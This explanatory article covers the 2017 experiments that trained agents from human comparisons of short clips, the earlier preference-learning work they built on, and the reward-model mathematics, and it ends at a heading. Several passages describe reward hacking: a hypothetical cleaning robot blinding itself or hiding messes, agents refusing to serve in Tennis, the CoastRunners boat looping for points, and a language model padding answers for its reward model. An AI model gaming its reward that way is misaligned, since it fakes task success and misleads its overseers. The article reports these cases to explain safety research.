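# Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences: the 2017 MuJoCo and Atari experiments and the origin of RLHF

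## Reinforcement learning, reward functions and the two test environments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Engineers use those judgements to train a model that predicts how good people would find a given behaviour, then train the system to score well on the model's predictions. Most people who know the term know it from ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as now one component of post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into a useful assistant.

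The experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which gave RLHF its modern form, used simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. The agents never saw a score. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and these choices were the agents' only information about the task. Three researchers at OpenAI and three at DeepMind released the paper in June 2017. Their method keeps ordinary reinforcement learning almost intact and replaces only the source of the reward.

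### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent, here a computer program, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulation or the physical world. At every step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. The rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes is called the policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

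Take Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth. The observation is the picture on the screen and the action is a joystick movement. The reward is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 at every other step. Since almost every step pays nothing, an agent that considered only the next reward would have no reason to move its paddle until it was too late. It therefore has to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Usually this is a discounted return:

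R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. Christiano and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for the Atari games. A point won 30 steps from now then counts for 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, and a point lost 100 steps from now counts for about −0.37. If no other points are won or lost, the return is about 0.37. Their Atari agents acted about 15 times a second, so 100 steps is less than seven seconds of play.

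OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* gives two reasons for discounting. Reward now is worth more than reward later, as with money, and the undiscounted sum may grow forever in a task that never ends. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the Atari games, where γ is 0.99. For the robots, the researchers used 0.995, which raises the limit to 200 and gives distant rewards more weight.

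### How a policy-gradient method learns

Several families of algorithms can search for a policy with a high return. The 2017 experiments used policy-gradient methods, in which the network assigns probabilities to actions and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. For a joystick, the network outputs one probability for each possible movement. For a robot's joints, where the action can be any force within a range, it typically outputs an average force for each joint, and the agent adds random noise. This randomness leads the agent to try actions it would otherwise not take.

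After a batch of play, the algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return to be expected from that situation. The difference is the action's advantage. Where the advantage is positive, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the same action becomes a little more probable in that situation, and where it is negative, a little less. The agent then plays another batch with the new policy and the cycle repeats. In symbols, the direction in which the weights move is

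∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) ],

where J is the expected return, π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to action aₜ after observation oₜ, Aₜ is the advantage of that action, and E stands for the average over many runs.

In Pong, suppose the agent expects a return of 0.10 from a certain position, but this time it moves the paddle up and gets 0.37. The advantage is 0.27, so the agent becomes more likely to move up the next time the ball is there. One good rally may be luck, so the algorithm averages over many steps before changing the policy much. Each update also favours actions that have already worked well, so the policy grows less random as training goes on and, as OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* notes, may settle on a mediocre strategy and never find a better one.

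TRPO and A2C, the two algorithms in the 2017 study, are refinements of this scheme. The update needs a numerical reward for every step. More importantly for RLHF, it works the same way whether that number comes from a game's score counter, a programmer's formula or a second neural network.

### Why writing a reward is hard

Pong has a built-in reward. Christiano and colleagues name two tasks that lack one: cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A person can see whether a table is clean, but a reward function has to compute a number from the robot's sensors, and it is not clear how to express a clean table or a properly scrambled egg in terms of pixels and joint angles. A programmer might use a simpler measure and reward the robot for every object that leaves the tabletop, but the robot could then earn the maximum reward by sweeping the plates onto the floor.

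This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the reward it is optimising by behaving in ways its designers did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had listed it as one of five practical research problems a year earlier, and Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked on both that paper and the 2017 experiments. The paper uses the example of a fictional office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when its environment is free of messes. The robot might disable its vision so that it finds no messes, cover them with something it cannot see through, or hide whenever people are around who could point out new ones.

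Actual games have the same problem in a milder form. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tested learning agents on 55 Atari games and compared them with trivial policies, including one that repeats a single action. Doing nothing scored best in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, because an agent that in effect refuses to play loses no points. In Tennis, an agent could prolong the game indefinitely by refusing to serve, so the software needed an option to end games after a set number of frames. The score recorded the points correctly, but an agent could get the best score in these games without learning to play them.

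*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a theoretical paper from 2022, gives an exact condition for when this can happen. It distinguishes the reward the designers care about from the proxy, the reward the agent trains on. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the attic is worth 1 and the other two rooms together are worth 2, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic then scores higher under the proxy (1 against 0), although cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is worth more (2 against 1). The proxy is hackable in this setting exactly when the two rewards rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order. Less drastic simplifications can also fail. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that gives each room the same value will rank cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth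 more.

Researchers now apply the term to a wide range of systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a drone that is rewarded for coverage by a hand-written formula and collects the reward by hovering near users while dangerously draining its battery. It also describes a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model, a network trained on data, associates length with quality. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, treats exploiting learned rewards as a separate mechanism from, for example, gaming visible test cases or tampering with a program's runtime environment.

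### Learning the reward from people

If people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, they can demonstrate the task and train the agent to imitate them. This fails when people cannot perform the task themselves. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and a very non-human shape. A person could instead reward the agent directly at each step, but deep reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to watch and score.

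RLHF reduces the amount of human feedback needed by training a model to score the agent in a person's place. Kaufmann and Weng (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the field broadly as reinforcement learning that learns from human feedback instead of an engineered reward function. In the 2017 version and most of its descendants, researchers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train a policy to maximise the reward model's output. The reward model can score every step the agent takes, including the great majority that no person sees. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), announcing the results in *Learning through human feedback*, describe this as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it.

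Learning rewards from human feedback was partly meant to improve safety. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), using a simple proxy for a complex goal, or getting the goal slightly wrong, can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behaviour, so it would help if people did not have to write goal functions at all. Reward hacking remains possible, however, because a learned reward model is itself a proxy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that rewards learned from human feedback help avoid the most obvious mistakes, but that agents can still hack them, even in simple environments. Both outcomes occurred in the 2017 experiments.

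### Simulated robots and Atari games

A method for tasks without a reward function is hard to test because there is no score to measure it against. Christiano and colleagues therefore did most of their testing on tasks that have a reward function. They hid the function from the agent during training, then used it to measure the agent's performance. In these experiments, "true reward" means only this built-in score, which may differ from what a person would want, as it does in Tennis.

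The robots are simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine that Todorov, Erez and Tassa introduced in *MuJoCo* (2012). The name stands for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact", and the software computes how jointed bodies move when forces act on them and when they touch the ground or each other. It was a commercial product at the time of the experiments. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, the company acquired the engine in October 2021 and released the source code in May 2022.

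Hopper is a flat, one-legged figure made of a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot. Each action sets three torques, or turning forces, one at each joint, and each observation is a list of 11 numbers, such as the height of the torso and the angles and speeds of the joints. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page describes a built-in reward that adds forward speed to a fixed bonus for every step on which the figure stays upright, then subtracts a small penalty for large torques. Half-Cheetah is a flat runner with a front and a back leg, six torques and 17 observed numbers. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page gives its reward as forward speed minus a torque penalty. Ant moves in three dimensions on four legs, with eight torques, and the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page lists a similar reward for moving forward and staying healthy. The 2017 versions differed a little from the documented ones.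 In particular, the researchers removed the torque penalty because a person judging a video cannot see torques.

The Arcade Learning Environment lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare and colleagues built it on an existing emulator, software that imitates the console. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, the joystick and its single button allow 18 actions, and the reward at each step is normally the change in the score. The emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the real console, which helps when an agent needs thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues used seven games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Their agents saw four successive images of the screen at a time, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, because a single image of Pong, for example, shows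 where the ball is but not which way it is going.

Besides withholding the true reward, the researchers removed other clues to it from the environments. Atari games show the score on the screen, where a network could in principle learn to read it, so they blacked out that area in all seven games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. The end of an episode can also reveal something about the task. If the simulation stops whenever Hopper falls over, for example, the agent gets a hint that falling is bad. The researchers replaced such endings in the robot tasks with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about in the same way as the rest of the reward. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when a game was over.

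With the true reward hidden, the researchers could train one agent on human comparisons and another on the true reward, and compare them on the same scale. They could also have a program answer the comparisons using the true reward, which showed how much of any shortfall came from human error. The robot tasks are a fairly easy test in one respect, because their built-in rewards are all simple polynomials of the observed quantities. The researchers acknowledge that a simpler way of learning the reward would have been enough for those tasks alone. They chose a neural network so that the same method could also handle goals with no such formula, such as the backflip.

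Christiano and colleagues built a training loop in which an agent acts in its environment, at first under a random policy. From time to time a person sees two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and says which is better or calls it a tie. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these answers to predict higher rewards for the behaviour people prefer. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward, and the next pairs of clips come from the agent's new behaviour.

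## Before 2017: teaching agents by human judgement on small problems

Most parts of this loop already existed. By 2012, researchers had trained agents on a trainer's approval, on rankings of whole runs and on comparisons of short clips. They had also built models of the trainer's judgement, so that an agent could improve without the trainer judging everything it did. But the tasks were small, such as getting a car up a hill, balancing a pole on a cart or finding the way out of a maze.

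### TAMER: approval at the press of a key

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A person watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve of what it just did or another to disapprove. The agent learns from these key presses a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how strongly the person would approve of action a in situation s. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

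A TAMER agent looks only one step ahead, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards. Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when judging it, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of many earlier actions earned a late reward. A smaller version of this problem remains because people take time to react. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. The researchers therefore spread the credit for each of the trainer's key presses evenly over the period from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds before it. An action that fell entirely within that period got about 38% of the credit (0.15/0.4).

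Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and 19 trained agents on Mountain Car. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines a game, while a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that the researchers tried reached about 30 after hundreds of games. Two search methods that used no human trainer eventually cleared roughly 350,000 and 590,000 lines a game, but they needed 5,000 and 3,000 games respectively to reach those scores. Most of the TAMER trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

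Human approval thus helped the agents improve quickly at first but did not lead to high final scores. One limit was the model of the trainer, a weighted sum of features that the researchers supplied. Such a model can work for Tetris if the features describe the board well, but it cannot learn its own features from pixels. The one-step rule also requires the trainer to plan ahead and recognise a good move well before its benefits appear. Knox, Stone and Breazeal later used TAMER to teach a physical robot several behaviours, as described in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. Christiano and colleagues note that an agent can learn the desired policy relatively quickly in the tasks used with TAMER. They also discuss related systems that learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which they considered infeasible for Atari games that take thousands of hours to learn.

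### Akrour and colleagues: ranking whole runs

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), asked the expert to rank behaviours instead of approving or disapproving of single actions. They were motivated by swarm robotics, in which many small robots work together. A designer may know what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do. The designer then cannot write a reward for one robot or demonstrate the right behaviour, but can still rank two attempts.

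In their method, the robot carries out a policy from start to finish and the expert ranks the run against earlier ones. The software groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. It then scores the run with a weighted sum:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the fraction of time spent in cluster i and wᵢ is the weight of that cluster. The software chooses weights that give the better run in each pair a higher score, by a margin of at least 1 where possible. With two clusters, "against a wall" (weight −1) and "in the open" (weight 2), a run that spends 70% of its time against the wall scores −0.1, and one that spends 20% there scores 1.4. A search procedure then tries many variations of the policy, scores them with U plus a bonus for being unlike earlier runs, and picks one to show the expert.

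In a simulated maze, a robot with eight infrared sensors reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. It needed 140 when the search used the expert's rankings directly, without a learned score. A fixed rule replaced the expert and ranked runs higher if they came closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced the number of rankings needed by choosing runs that were likely either to beat the best one so far or to reveal something useful about the expert's preferences. They tested the method on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, where the policy sets a monthly drug dose based on tumour size and toxicity. After about 15 rankings, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. The rankings were synthetic labels, made by a program rather than a person.

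Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, allowed for the user's mistakes. Their method needed two comparisons on average to balance a pole on a cart, about 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright and about 30 to learn a grid of 25 squares. Again the users were mostly simulated. When the software assumed that the user was less reliable than it was, it learned more slowly and kept showing the user poor runs. Poor runs are hard to tell apart, so the simulated user then made more mistakes.

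In the 2011 and 2012 versions, the software formed the clusters by itself, so Christiano and colleagues are not quite right to say that this work assumed rewards linear in hand-coded features. The larger obstacle was the number of clusters, and Akrour and colleagues named its exponential growth as their main limitation. If each observed quantity is divided into ten ranges, two quantities give 100 combinations, while the 17 numbers observed in Half-Cheetah give 10¹⁷. A robot would visit only a tiny fraction of these, but the learned score would give no credit for reaching a cluster that had not appeared in any earlier run, even if the new behaviour resembled a familiar good one.

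Whole runs are also slow to judge. A Mountain Car run could last 1,000 steps. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues criticised their own earlier method because long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely. They had already noted that an expert who judges a whole run may be responding to one fragment of it.

### Wilson and colleagues: comparing short clips

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes a method in which a rater sees two short trajectory fragments that begin in the same state and picks the one closer to the desired behaviour. The fragments lasted 10 or 20 steps in three of the four tasks. In the bicycle task they lasted 300 steps, which was still only a few seconds of riding.

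This method learns no reward function. It assumes that the rater has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that is closer to what the target policy would have done from the same starting point. If d₁ and d₂ are the two clips' distances from the target behaviour, then

P(rater prefers clip 1) = Φ((d₂ − d₁)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how noisy the rater's answers are. Equal distances give a probability of 0.5. If clip 1 is closer by exactly σ, the probability is about 0.84. The algorithm draws a sample of policies that fit the answers so far and uses them both to estimate the target and to choose the next question.

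In Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen for how much their answers would change the algorithm's beliefs were as useful as more than 500 random ones. On the bicycle and on Acrobot, a two-link robot that swings itself up into a handstand, choosing questions this way was only slightly better than choosing them at random. A program with access to a near-optimal policy answered every question.

The policies had between 12 and 100 adjustable numbers, and the algorithm had to simulate many runs to work out which settings fitted the answers. It also needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state, and a supply of sensible starting states. Choosing those states took care even for the bicycle, because from most positions the rider falls whatever the policy does. Christiano and colleagues could not assume that they could reset to arbitrary states, since an agent in their environments might never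 be able to reach a randomly chosen state. Their clips generally begin in different states, so a rater may prefer a clip partly because it started from a better position. Christiano's team also doubted whether the 2012 method would work with real people or on complex tasks.

### What the 2017 method inherited

Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of collecting comparisons closely follows Wilson's. Training an agent on predictions of a trainer's judgements goes back at least to TAMER, which also showed that people with no technical background could do the training.

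The 2017 experiments were new in their scale. A neural network replaced the weighted sum, so nobody had to decide in advance which features of a game or a robot's movement mattered. According to the researchers, Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, while their robots had dozens. The raters in their main experiments were contractors who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task.

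A deep network needs many more comparisons to learn a reward than a short weighted sum does, so it mattered that people could compare short clips quickly. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, for less than ten times as much human time. That implies each comparison took less than a tenth as long on average, which is plausible because contractors needed only three to five seconds for the average pair of clips. The estimate is rough, because programs answered most of Akrour's comparisons, so there was little human time to measure against.

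### The safety motive

The earlier researchers mainly wanted to make agents easier to program or quicker to train. Several of the 2017 authors also worked on AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper with the office-cleaning robot, described the problem of scalable oversight, or how to train a system when the judgement that matters takes too much time or effort to ask for often. For the cleaning robot, this might be the opinion of a user who had spent hours inspecting the office. Checking whether the user notices any dirt on arrival is quicker but easier to fool. Among other things, the paper suggested giving an agent its reward on only a small fraction of steps and training a model to predict the rest. The 2017 method works in much the same way, with human comparisons as the scarce information.

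In December 2016 OpenAI published an example of reward hacking in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the way. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average. A person comparing a clip of this boat with a clip of one heading for the finish would easily have picked the second as better.

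In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on the method from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it to take highly rated actions. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to work on remedies, such as using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, but these also depended on learning from expensive human evaluations. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought such learning was impractical, so he set out to show it could be done. He had considered using only synthetic labels, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded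 him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

### Did RLHF speed up AI?

When Christiano published this account in January 2023, RLHF was already part of ChatGPT. Critics in the safety community argued that the method had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He also argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what AI could do and made later progress more abrupt.

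One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. The commenter thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mostly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the underlying model had improved in ways the public had not yet noticed. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

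Christiano and the commenter were both giving estimates not based on measurements, and they agreed more closely on the money than on its consequences. Christiano accepted that $10 billion was plausible once the commenter explained that it was out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought forward the arrival of human-level AI by one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16. Christiano thought his own work at OpenAI had brought it forward by perhaps a few days.

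They also disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. The commenter replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would also have come without Christiano, which weakens the case that his work was beneficial. He answered that developing it early let researchers start on harder problems sooner.

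Christiano conceded part of this point. The follow-up techniques he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well with models of GPT-3's size. They needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they became interesting. He therefore thought the most compelling objection was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on methods that worked better at small scale.

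## June 2017: learning a reward from comparisons of short clips

The reward model has to predict a reward for every step, but the raters only compared whole clips, each many steps long. The researchers therefore needed a way to turn a choice between two clips into a reward for each step.

### What the raters saw and were told

The contractors saw one pair of clips after another on a web page. The screenshot that Leike and colleagues published shows two clips of the game Qbert side by side, with four buttons labeled "Left is better", "Right is better", "It's a tie" and "Can't tell". The arrow keys were a faster way to answer. Robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes RL-Teacher, an open-source release of the interface and the reward model.

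Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while for longer clips the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the length. They tried to pick the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially in the robot tasks.

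The instructions told contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in it. Atari raters first had to play the game for five minutes. They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so it deserved no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level. If a clip began after the agent had died, they could treat it as average play, but a clip that showed the agent dying was definitely bad.

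Each task also had its own short guide:

- **Hopper:** the robot's centre should move to the right, and moving left is worse than standing still. If the two clips are roughly level on that, the one with the higher centre wins.
- **Ant:** standing upright comes first, and speed to the right only breaks ties.
- **Seaquest:** the submarine should shoot fish and enemy submarines and pick up divers. Running out of air or getting hit is very bad.
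- **Reacher,** a robot arm that has to reach a target: being near the target for part of the clip and far away for the rest is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout.

To agree with raters following the Reacher rule, the reward model has to learn a penalty that grows faster than the distance. If the penalty at each step were proportional to the distance, the two kinds of clip could receive equal total penalties.

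The guides were so specific that they left contractors little room for their own taste. The experiments on standard tasks therefore tested whether a network could recover, from comparisons alone, a goal the researchers could already put into words, rather than whether it could learn the contractors' own preferences.

The software stored each answer as a triple containing the two clips and a pair of numbers, μ₁ and μ₂, for the share of the rater's vote that went to each clip. A vote for the first clip was (1, 0), a vote for the second was (0, 1) and a tie was (0.5, 0.5). A tie trained the reward model to give the two clips about the same total reward, whereas "can't tell" answers were thrown away and had no effect on the model.

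### From a choice between clips to a reward for each step

The reward model first scores every step in both clips, and the software adds up the scores. Call the totals R₁ and R₂. The probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is then

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to calculate scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Here the clips are the players and the rater decides who won. The sum has no discounting, so the formula implies that the rater doesn't care whether something good happens early or late in the clip.

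If the predicted totals are 2.0 for clip 1 and 0.5 for clip 2, then exp(2.0) is 7.39, exp(0.5) is 1.65, and P is 7.39/9.04, or 0.82. The reward model therefore predicts that about four in five raters will choose clip 1.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the answers that raters actually gave as probable as possible. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

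loss = −μ₁ log P − μ₂ log(1 − P),

using natural logarithms. If the rater picks clip 1, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the rater picks clip 2, it is −log 0.18, or 1.70. A tie costs the average of the two, 0.95. The software adds up the losses over the stored comparisons.

The loss also determines how much each answer changes the predictions. A vote for clip 1 pushes the predicted reward of every step in clip 1 up with a strength of 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, and that of every step in clip 2 down with the same strength. A vote for clip 2 pushes in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.82, because that answer was more surprising. All 25 steps in an Atari clip get the same push, because a single comparison can't show which of them made the difference. Over thousands of comparisons, steps that make no difference appear about as often in losing clips as in winning ones, so their pushes roughly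 cancel. Steps in which the submarine shoots a fish appear more often in winning clips, so their predicted reward rises.

Comparisons between clips of equal length, however many there are, can't determine the overall level of the reward. Suppose the network added 3 to its output at every step. Over 25 steps, both totals would rise by 75, to 77.0 and 75.5, but the difference would still be 1.5 and P would still be 0.82. In general, adding a constant c to every step of two clips that are k steps long adds kc to both totals, which cancels in R₂ − R₁. This ambiguity is one reason the researchers rescaled the predicted rewards before training the agent on them.

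The missing constant does no harm if the agent can't influence how long a run lasts, because every policy's return then shifts by the same amount. In a task that never ends, with γ at 0.99, adding c to every reward raises every return by 100c. The constant can do great harm if the agent's behaviour decides when the run ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. If 2 points are added to every step, the agent gains 1 point per step and its best policy is to stay away from the goal forever, but the comparisons would be exactly the same. Christiano and colleagues had removed endings that depended on the agent's behaviour to avoid giving hints, which also protected them from this problem. Knox and colleagues suspect that the problem partly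 explains why researchers so often give every run the same length.

### Allowing for mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong key or miss what happened. Under the plain formula, the probability of the "wrong" answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between the totals grows, whereas a real person's error rate does not. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater has a 10% chance of answering at random. Half of those random answers go to each clip, so the probability becomes

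P′ = 0.9P + 0.05.

In the worked example, 0.82 falls to 0.79. The loss rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.24, if the rater picks clip 1, and falls from 1.70 to 1.54 if the rater picks clip 2. The effect is much larger when one clip is obviously better:

| Predicted lead of clip 1 | P | P′ | Loss if the rater picks clip 2, plain formula | Same, with the 10% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
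| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.95 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

With the allowance for mistakes, every answer has a probability of at least 0.05, so one wrong answer can add no more than −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. Under the plain formula, the loss from one answer has no upper limit. A careless answer about an obvious pair could outweigh dozens of correct ones, and the network would have to move its predictions closer together to reduce the loss.

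The allowance also reduces how much a rater's mistake changes the predictions. When clip 1 leads by 10, a vote for clip 2 pushes the predictions with a strength of almost 1 under the plain formula and less than 0.001 under the adjusted one, so training almost ignores it. But the loss is the same whether the rater or the reward model is wrong, so if the network is confidently wrong about some kind of clip, a correct answer will barely change its predictions either.

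### Two architectures, three networks

For the robots, the reward model takes in the observation and action at a single step and outputs one number. It has two hidden layers of 64 units each. For Half-Cheetah, which has 23 inputs, the model has about 5,800 adjustable weights.

The Atari version receives the same four screen images as the policy but does not receive the joystick action. Four convolutional layers detect small visual patterns anywhere on the screen. Each layer has 16 filters, which measure 7 pixels across in the first layer, 5 in the second and 3 in the last two. A layer of 64 units then combines the results into one number.

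The main human-feedback run on each robot task used 700 comparisons. The reward network had several times as many weights, so it could easily memorise the answers and learn nothing that carried over to new clips. Christiano and colleagues took several precautions against this.

They trained three reward models at once and averaged their predictions. Each model learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. Because the models were trained on somewhat different data, they made somewhat different mistakes, which partly canceled out in the average.

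For each network they also held out 1/e of the data, about 37%, to check its predictions on comparisons it had not trained on. The paper doesn't explain this fraction, but sampling with replacement leaves out about the same share on average. In 700 draws from 700 comparisons, the chance that a given comparison is never drawn is (1 − 1/700)⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The held-out set was presumably the comparisons that were never drawn, about 257 of the 700.

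The researchers used the held-out comparisons to set the strength of the regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages a network from fitting every quirk in its data. They adjusted the penalty during training to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio means the network is memorising and the penalty should be larger, while a lower one means the penalty can be reduced so that the network fits the data more closely. Automatic adjustment suits a growing data set, since the right penalty for the first hundred comparisons is unlikely to be right for the first thousand. The Atari networks also used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

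### Choosing which clips to compare

Having three networks also gave the researchers an easy way to choose which pairs of clips to show the rater. The software drew about ten times as many pairs as the rater would see. Each network predicted which clip the rater would prefer in each pair, and the software selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

Suppose the networks predict that the rater will prefer clip 1 with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. The average is 0.5 for both pairs. For the first pair, at least one network must be badly wrong, and the rater's answer will show which. For the second, the networks all predict that the clips are about equally good, so an answer would probably add little.

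Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They wrote that the software should ideally estimate how much each answer would help the learner, which is closer to what Akrour's group had tried in 2012. One weakness of using disagreement among three networks is that it can be highest for strange clips that the agent will rarely produce again, where even a correct answer does little to improve its behaviour.

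### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters in effect add up the reward inside each clip and tend to choose the clip with the larger total. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who created TAMER, and their colleagues call this total the partial return. In a 2022 paper, they argue that people often judge how good the agent's decisions were instead.

They measure this by regret, the amount of return that the agent gave away during the clip by not acting as well as possible. If actions have predictable results,

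regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)],

where R is the true reward collected in the clip and V(s) is the return that the best possible policy would collect from situation s onwards. The probability of preferring a clip then depends on the difference in regret, through the same kind of formula as before.

Suppose the agent, which loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, starts five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the 2017 formula gives each a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. In the first clip, V goes from −5 to −3, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the second, V goes from −5 to −7, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret formula gives the first clip a probability of 0.98, which is much closer to what most people would say.

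The two can also rank clips in opposite orders. In another of the paper's examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it by the end of the clip, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it has lost nothing yet, but the second was driven far better.

#### The evidence from human raters

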